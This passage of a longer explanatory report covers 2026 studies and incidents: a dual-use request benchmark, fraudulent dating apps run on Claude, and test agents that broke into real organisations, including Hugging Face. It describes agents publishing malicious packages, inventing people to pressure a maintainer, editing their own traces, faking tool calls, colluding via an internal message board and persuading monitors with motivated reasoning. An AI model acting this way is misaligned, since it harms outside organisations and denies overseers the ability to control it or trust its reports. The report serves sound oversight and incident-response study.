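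*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether limited answers are actually safe. It used 115 sets of requests, each based on a single task. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that fits either purpose, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for 805 requests in all. In a made-up example, the benign version might ask how to find weak passwords so that a company can reset them, the malicious version might ask how to find them in order to break in, and the dual-use version would ask how to find them without giving a reason. Since the task stays the same within a set, a change in the answer should reflect the stated purpose rather than the subject or difficulty.

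GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students then reviewed every set. On average, the students agreed that 97.8% of the dual-use requests had both a plausible benign use and a plausible malicious one.

The researchers gave the requests to 20 models. An AI grader scored each answer for helpfulness, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0-to-1 scale, with unsafe answers getting zero. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious requests lower these averages because a safe answer to one often can't be very helpful. On dual-use requests alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.63 and the average across all models was 0.48.

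The study also counted how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task (benign, dual-use and malicious), because an average can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model is safe on 80% of tasks in each version. If it fails on the same tasks in every version, it is safe on all three versions of 80% of tasks. If it never fails on more than one version of the same task, that figure drops to 40%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent.

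One result strongly supports limited answers. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a request safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness, so a model can be nearly as useful to an honest user without knowing the purpose. The low scores on dual-use requests came mostly from unsafe answers.

Much depended on the kind of limit. Models almost never refused dual-use requests outright, and their other answers fell into three groups:

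| Type of answer to a dual-use request | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original question | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Leaving out the steps evidently doesn't make an answer safe. If somebody asks how a mass export of mailboxes could go unnoticed, a general answer might still explain what activity security staff tend to overlook. A model that reframes the request would explain how to set up an alert for mass exports, which is much more useful to an honest administrator than to a thief.

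However, the table doesn't prove that general answers are worse than direct ones, because the models may have answered the riskiest requests in general terms. To find out whether general answers are worse, researchers would have to make the models answer each request in all three ways.

Models also sometimes gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same request. Each set had five wordings of the dual-use request with the same meaning. On average, models answered all five safely in 53.2% of sets, all five unsafely in 21.4%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in the remaining 25.4%. The wordings didn't imply different purposes, so purpose can't explain the mixed answers. Some of the inconsistency may be chance, since most of the models ran at settings that allow their answers to vary between runs. Either way, a user who gets a safe answer may well get an unsafe one by rewording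 the question.

Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely and asked whether a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal was appropriate. Some models mostly chose the full answer, so they had failed to recognise the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should hold back but had given the unsafe details anyway, a failure that better reading of intent wouldn't fix.

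Readers should treat these numbers with some caution. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and also came first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and came joint second. The researchers compared Claude's grades with people's on a sample of answers from a single model. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points for dual-use requests and by about 0.2 for benign and malicious ones.

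The larger limitation is that the test measures only how models respond to a purpose that users reveal. That is useful to know, but a competent thief would send the dual-use or benign version. A model that responded ideally to all three versions would give full help to a thief who lied. Adjusting help to the stated purpose protects people from careless criminals, but from capable ones only if they could do little damage with the full answer an honest user would get.

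### Toxin research and a dating app

Anthropic's September report describes two researchers whose work on toxins was hard to judge even with weeks of text to read. One used Claude to build a catalogue of compounds from animal venoms and a system for improving them. The stated aim was painkillers and other medicines, but the same system could have produced substances that incapacitate people. The other was redesigning several toxins by computer for a national research programme, also largely with medical aims. That researcher told Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins the work involved.

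Such vagueness is suspicious but not conclusive, because somebody hiding a weapons programme would want it and so might a scientist protecting unpublished results. Some of Anthropic's concern came from the context. Both projects had state support, and international assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in the first researcher's country. Anthropic doesn't allege that either researcher meant harm. It banned both accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from regions where it doesn't offer the service.

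Anthropic designed its biology classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so the classifier had let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier alone can't both allow the beneficial uses and prevent the harmful ones. It now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Anthropic sells such access and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the Bayesian argument regardless of that interest.

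In the toxin cases, Anthropic could read the work in detail and still not tell what it was for. In the case of a network of fake dating apps, each conversation was easy to understand, but the fraud was in the business around the conversations. A studio in China used Claude to help build more than 20 apps and then to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented characters, who exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

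The studio also hired real people, about one for every three invented characters, to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. It used other companies' models to suggest replies for these workers and to create profile pictures. No single AI provider handled the whole operation, and the studio reached Claude through resellers.

According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. That account may be slightly too generous, because the instructions told the characters never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls, which should have raised some suspicion. But a legitimate companion app might give similar instructions to keep a story going for users who know they are talking to a machine. Somebody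 had to see the advertising or the payment screens to tell the two apart, and Apple, Google and the customers were better placed to see them. Even the app stores had difficulty, because the studio had built the apps to hide some of their features during review.

In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character anyway. Users in some of these exchanges had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The replies alone would not have shown that the model's reasoning had identified the harm.

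## Whether a model's account of its own actions can be trusted

In the dating-app case, the model's reasoning revealed something true that its replies didn't show. But reasoning can also mislead, by leaving out what drove the behaviour or by giving a justification that the evidence doesn't support. Researchers call the match between a model's account and the real cause of its behaviour *faithfulness*, which is hard to measure because somebody has to know the real cause first.

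### Planting a cause

One way to test a model's account of its actions is to introduce a cause that the account should mention. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

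Both models and the percentages are long out of date. The questions were also short enough for a model to use a hint without writing anything down, and the case for trusting written reasoning was always weakest on easy tasks.

Much stronger models can still leave things out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try. It found no sign that they were hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so the evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

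An agent that works for a day or more leaves a much longer account of its actions than a model answering a quiz. In 2026, several such agents attacked real organisations, and investigators had to decide how much of the agents' accounts to believe.

### The claim that Claude thought it was in a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to touch.

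Anthropic first described the models' attacks on real targets as closer to operational failures, saying that the models had apparently attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this claim as too strong, writing that it should not have made it "based solely on what Claude said it believed" and that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion.

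The worst case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security companies' scanners. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The model called its surroundings a simulation almost throughout its reasoning, but at one point it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

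### Showing the same evidence to a fresh copy

To test whether the evidence had really been so ambiguous, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as evidence of a real system for about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

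This comparison is a little unfair to the original model. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original wrote down its thoughts as it worked. The original had also been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. But it should have given that reason less weight as contrary evidence accumulated, and it instead interpreted the evidence as support. When the security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

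An unreleased research model that had broken into an outside company's system in another of the incidents is a fairer comparison. It had spent roughly 50,000 tokens working out whether its internet was real, so it could hardly have overlooked the question. In its reasoning, the model labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while fresh copies labelled 66% as real. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5 but in the same direction.

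Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided on the upload, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. Something other than the evidence was evidently affecting the answers, because the signs that the internet was real had grown stronger over that period. The figure later rose again to about 40%, just after the software had replaced older material with a summary for the second time.

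### Changing the facts and running it again

If a belief explains an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, to what the model had just seen. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

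Mythos 5 did respond to stronger evidence. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model did not upload the package by the original route in any run. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Whether the machine was real or simulated therefore affected what the model did, but apparently only when the evidence was unambiguous.

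Even if a model sincerely thinks it is more likely to be in a simulation, its doubt is often a good enough reason to stop. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. By the same comparison of benefit and damage that applies to dual-use requests, continuing is then wrong if the damage would be more than 19 times the benefit. The damage from attacking strangers' computers for the sake of a test surely exceeds that.

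Much of the behaviour may come from a tendency to continue whatever the model is already doing, rather than from self-deception. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A model with this tendency will also tend to write reasoning that justifies continuing.

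### Private answers and hidden doubts

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When Anthropic asked the question about real-world harm in the usual way, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, this rose to 27%, though the model still denied any harm in nearly three-quarters of its answers. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. That seems plausible, but telling a model that its answer is private may also suggest that there is something to confess.

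Pressing the model further mostly made its answers less useful. When it had admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In the exchange where it had given a probability of 5%, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

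These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of one belief, but they aren't necessarily lies. The model may have had no settled view and produced whichever answer best fitted the latest question. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

The model's activations didn't settle whether it believed its environment was simulated. Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns activations into short descriptions, to examine 234 actions where the model had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the description contained a sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text didn't. The other tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found traces of words like "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences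 that called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in comparable text. Both results suggest that the model may have had doubts it didn't state. But the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and even if they were all accurate, they would give no reason to question the other four-fifths of the statements.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers where the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It found a stable signal in 103 of them, or 4%. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions suggested rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may just have described the text. Anthropic considers the activation evidence only weakly suggestive, and inconclusive on its own.

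### An agent that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different excuse. In an exercise, it had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing for a long time, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead, downloading users' data and altering records. It made the same mistake in four runs.

The model's reasoning plainly described the website and its users as real. When Anthropic interrupted the attack to ask whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It said it had authorisation 75% of the time, usually because it assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise network.

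Anthropic tested both parts of this account by changing one fact at a time:

| What the model saw | Runs in which it acted on the real site | Runs that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

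More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's conduct, as one would expect if the model already accepted that it was. Evidence about permission, which the model had given as its reason, made a large difference. The model's account therefore passes a test that Mythos 5's account mostly fails, which is whether conduct changes with the stated reason.

That doesn't make the belief reasonable. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of runs. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. The concession is weaker evidence than the reruns, since the question more or less invited it. But the model can't have examined its belief much beforehand if it abandoned it at the first direct question.

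### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

A false account does more damage if another safeguard relies on it. Anthropic's offline monitor is a model that checks finished transcripts, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated and therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

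A model's reasoning can help monitors catch harm they would otherwise miss, so they shouldn't ignore it entirely. The offline monitor caught the research model's incident, but it probably wouldn't have if the model hadn't eventually identified the harm in its reasoning, because the actions alone didn't make the harm obvious. It is sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the two results differ, although this produces more false alarms.

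Other safeguards would have done better, though not always by detecting what was going on. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts. They also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, because they block offensive hacking whether or not the target is real. This makes it hard to get past them by claiming that the target is simulated, but it also means they would block a hacking test.

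The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because those looked so much like a normal exercise. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which it built to detect agents leaving their sandboxes, caught all of this behaviour. They don't have to determine what the agent believed, because the record shows when an agent leaves its sandbox.

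### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident the same month, in a similar exercise run with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cybersecurity classifiers off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

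In August, UK AISI said it couldn't yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic examined the same runs and counted nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as containing unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Arghire described the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty (*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

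The institute then replayed the incident from the moment when the model was about to submit its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the software's summary of the model's earlier work, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. With each version of the summary, they let the model carry on while another model invented the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model separately about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

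After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The rate may be less extreme than it looks. A true rate of 90% could still produce 25 out of 25, and the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The model was also already deep in the plan, where Anthropic had found momentum to be strong. Where the information appears may matter too, since one blunt line in the latest tool output stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but a summary full of such lines didn't stop it here. None of this explains the difference between what the model answered and what it did, because both came from the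 same summary.

Other models had the same gap. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A company measuring a model's honesty could therefore get a much better or worse figure depending on which question it asked.

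Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route had to be part of it. In 12% of answers, the model cited dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, even though the actual year was 2026.

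All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, which the researchers call *motivated reasoning*. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The count may be biased, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook. Still, a model that was merely confused should have made invalid arguments for both conclusions at least some of the time.

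Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included any reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, there was no justification for a reader to assess.

### When the environment really is simulated

Researchers can't safely repeat these incidents on the real internet, so they build simulations. In a simulation, a model that calls its surroundings fake is correct, which makes its bad conduct harder to interpret.

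In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something as fake, but what it treated as fake varied. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real and decided instead that the people were bots or actors. Because the model changed its excuse so easily to fit the evidence, the excuse probably isn't what causes the behaviour, though Anthropic didn't repeat its detailed tests on these runs.

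UK AISI ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% or less. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already warned that Astra did this more than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, so a model's behaviour seems to depend heavily on the task.

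Astra is also the hardest of these models to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought the results were genuine. But the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and the summer's incidents are a good reason not to rely on a model to tell whether its results are genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

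A model's good conduct in a test may not carry over to real use if the model detects the test. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The institute therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain in a situation that didn't look like a test. According to the publication Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had the same difficulty with Astra, which may have detected more tests than it mentioned because it writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors.

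When Opus 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason it gave was that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to open an account. If these were the models' real reasons, GPT-5.5's perfect score is much less reassuring than it looks, because a more capable model would get past the obstacles. Researchers could test this by removing the obstacles and rerunning the scenarios.

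Anthropic attributes models' tendency to think they are in a simulation partly to the fact that many training environments are simulations, so the guess is usually right. It also found that training on impossible tasks, where the model earns its reward only by accepting failure, reduced biased reasoning. It had left an early set of these environments out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake.

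### Checking an account, and what belief can mean

Suppose the mailbox agent copies all 400 mailboxes from the company's live server and reports in the morning that it did so thinking the server was a test copy. The company can check the first part of that report, the copying, against the server's log. The log should be one that the agent can't write to, because Mythos 5 edited its own traces on the open-source project.

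The second half needs different tests. The company can show the server's responses to fresh copies of the model and ask what kind of server produced them. If nearly all the copies identify it as live, the evidence was clear enough, and the agent either missed it or explained it away. The company can then rerun the job with a clear notice that the server is live. If the agent stops this time, its mistake about the server probably explains the export. If it carries on, the mistake doesn't excuse the export, even if the agent reports it sincerely.

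A model's promise about its future conduct can fail if the model decides when the promise applies. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it then went on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. When Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the target was real, it backed off every time. The promise was probably accurate, but the model was left to decide whether the target was real. A company that wants to rely on such a promise has to establish the condition itself, for example with a notice the agent can't miss.

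Some self-reports have no good test yet. If an agent reports that it was confident, or that it had a doubt it didn't write down, nobody can confirm the report because the tools for reading activations are still too unreliable.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. What a person says, what they would conclude from the same evidence on a calm day, and what they act on usually agree. These differed in Mythos 5, which described the internet as simulated, while fresh copies of it mostly judged the evidence to be real. Its actions hardly depended on the question until somebody settled it outright. There may be no answer to which of these was its true belief.

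For deciding what went wrong, it is most useful to say that a model believes something to the extent that it would act differently if shown otherwise. In that sense, Opus 4.7 did believe, carelessly, that it had permission, and clearer permissions would largely have prevented its attack. Mythos 5 believed only weakly that it was in a simulation, so better information would not have been enough, and somebody had to change its training or physically keep it off the internet. The companies it attacked suffered the same loss however strongly it held that belief.

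## Whether organisations find out in time, and what they do when they suspect harm

How much damage an agent does to strangers depends largely on how soon somebody notices and stops it. Organisations can fail to stop it in time because nobody notices the harm, or because somebody notices a warning and does nothing. OpenAI failed in both ways in the summer of 2026, when its test agents broke into Hugging Face. A year earlier, it had faced a harder decision about a user whose account worried its staff. They closed the account without telling the police, and about eight months later the user killed eight people.

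### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, on models whose usual safeguards it had switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, many of them exchanged messages through an internal software server, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how much people at the two companies knew, and when:

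| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the server as a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert, which they traced to test agents using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
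| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | The server had failed, and somebody had created an unauthorised user on it | Rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents running on an unknown model | Told the police and the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert about unusual activity connected with the same server | Began stopping the tests |
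| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The on-call staff knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and using the server to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also singled out the staff's decision to let the test continue. They may have thought the agents were doing what the hacking test required. That mistake is understandable, because hacking inside such a test looks much the same whether or not it is about to spread beyond it.

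The responders on 5 July had different evidence. They could see that somebody had taken control of the server, so they treated it as a break-in, removed the exposed credentials and fixed the known vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

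Each of these signs, on its own, could look like a local fault. Together they showed that agents were cooperating without permission, could take over OpenAI's own systems and had found ways onto the internet. OpenAI had all of this information before the attack, but it seems that no single person did.

### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack but had almost no evidence about the attacker. It described the attacker as a swarm of agents in short-lived sandboxes, which fitted OpenAI's tests well, but it didn't know whether the model behind them was hosted or open-weight.

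When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies could have solved the case together. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Someone who had read Hugging Face's description and also knew about the message board might have asked a different question.

The alert of 19 July had no visible connection to Hugging Face. While following it up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI, but had apparently not recognised it by 16 July.

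Matching the credentials manually achieved what the agent attribution protocol is meant to do routinely. It worked because OpenAI searched its own records and shared what it found. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. The delay might have been much longer if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion either.

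### Pausing a test by default

OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it has changed its rules. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

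This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If they had paused everything within an hour of the alert, the agents would probably not have reached those secrets.

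A low threshold makes sense here because a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI loses some computing time, a researcher is annoyed, and the test restarts the next day.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI had studied the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the incident is a weak test of them. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviour staff must report upwards, and who can stop a test, deals more directly with what went wrong.

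Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Activity on that scale should have been easy to notice, though no human could have read it all. The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

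The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so they can't confirm its explanation of why the warnings stayed apart. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment. Their inquiry was useful for understanding the agents, but it didn't cover the company's conduct. METR's later agreement with Anthropic looks better in this respect. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

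### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It tried to contact the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

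Anthropic's first search, in July, missed an incident because it didn't include all the runs that had had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of these runs, one of which contained a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undiscovered since January, about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

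Finding all four again is reassuring, but only a little. Suppose a search has a 75% chance of catching any one incident, independently of the others. It will catch all four known ones about 32% of the time, since

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

So a search that misses a quarter of incidents could easily have passed this check. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which made the check even easier to pass.

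Each stage can miss harm. The first would miss harm that leaves no trace of the internet in the transcript, such as damage to a company's internal systems. In the second, Claude has to recognise an attack from the record, and the attacking model's reasoning can mislead it, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. Sometimes, as with the research model, the record alone barely shows the harm.

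A transcript can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined at OpenAI had faked some of their tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but better fakes would have been harder to find. Anthropic reports no attempts by Claude to hide evidence in its four incidents. Even so, a company looking for intrusions should compare transcripts with network logs, which record where the traffic went regardless of what the agent wrote.

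None of these searches covered customers' use of the models, where a provider would need to find harm in private conversations and then decide what to do about the user.

### The account that OpenAI closed

The main facts of the Tumbler Ridge case are undisputed. Urquhart (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* that OpenAI identified the shooter's account in June 2025 and banned it for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI considered alerting the police but did not, according to The Associated Press (2026). On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, the account's 18-year-old owner, shot eight people dead in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at its secondary school, and then killed herself.

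OpenAI went to the police after the shooting. It said the shooter had got round the ban with a second account. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that the company had not reported her the year before, according to Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI*.

OpenAI said that it referred users to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that in June 2025 it had not found credible or imminent planning. Later in February, it told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never discuss a target, a method and a date with ChatGPT. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

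The old threshold suited emergencies. If somebody writes that they are on their way to a school with a gun, the police have to act within minutes. But it worked badly for a person who might attack months later, because the danger was not yet imminent when OpenAI's staff read the conversations, and after the ban they could no longer monitor the account. Closing an account takes a tool away from the user but does not protect the people whom the user might hurt.

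### What the lawsuits claim

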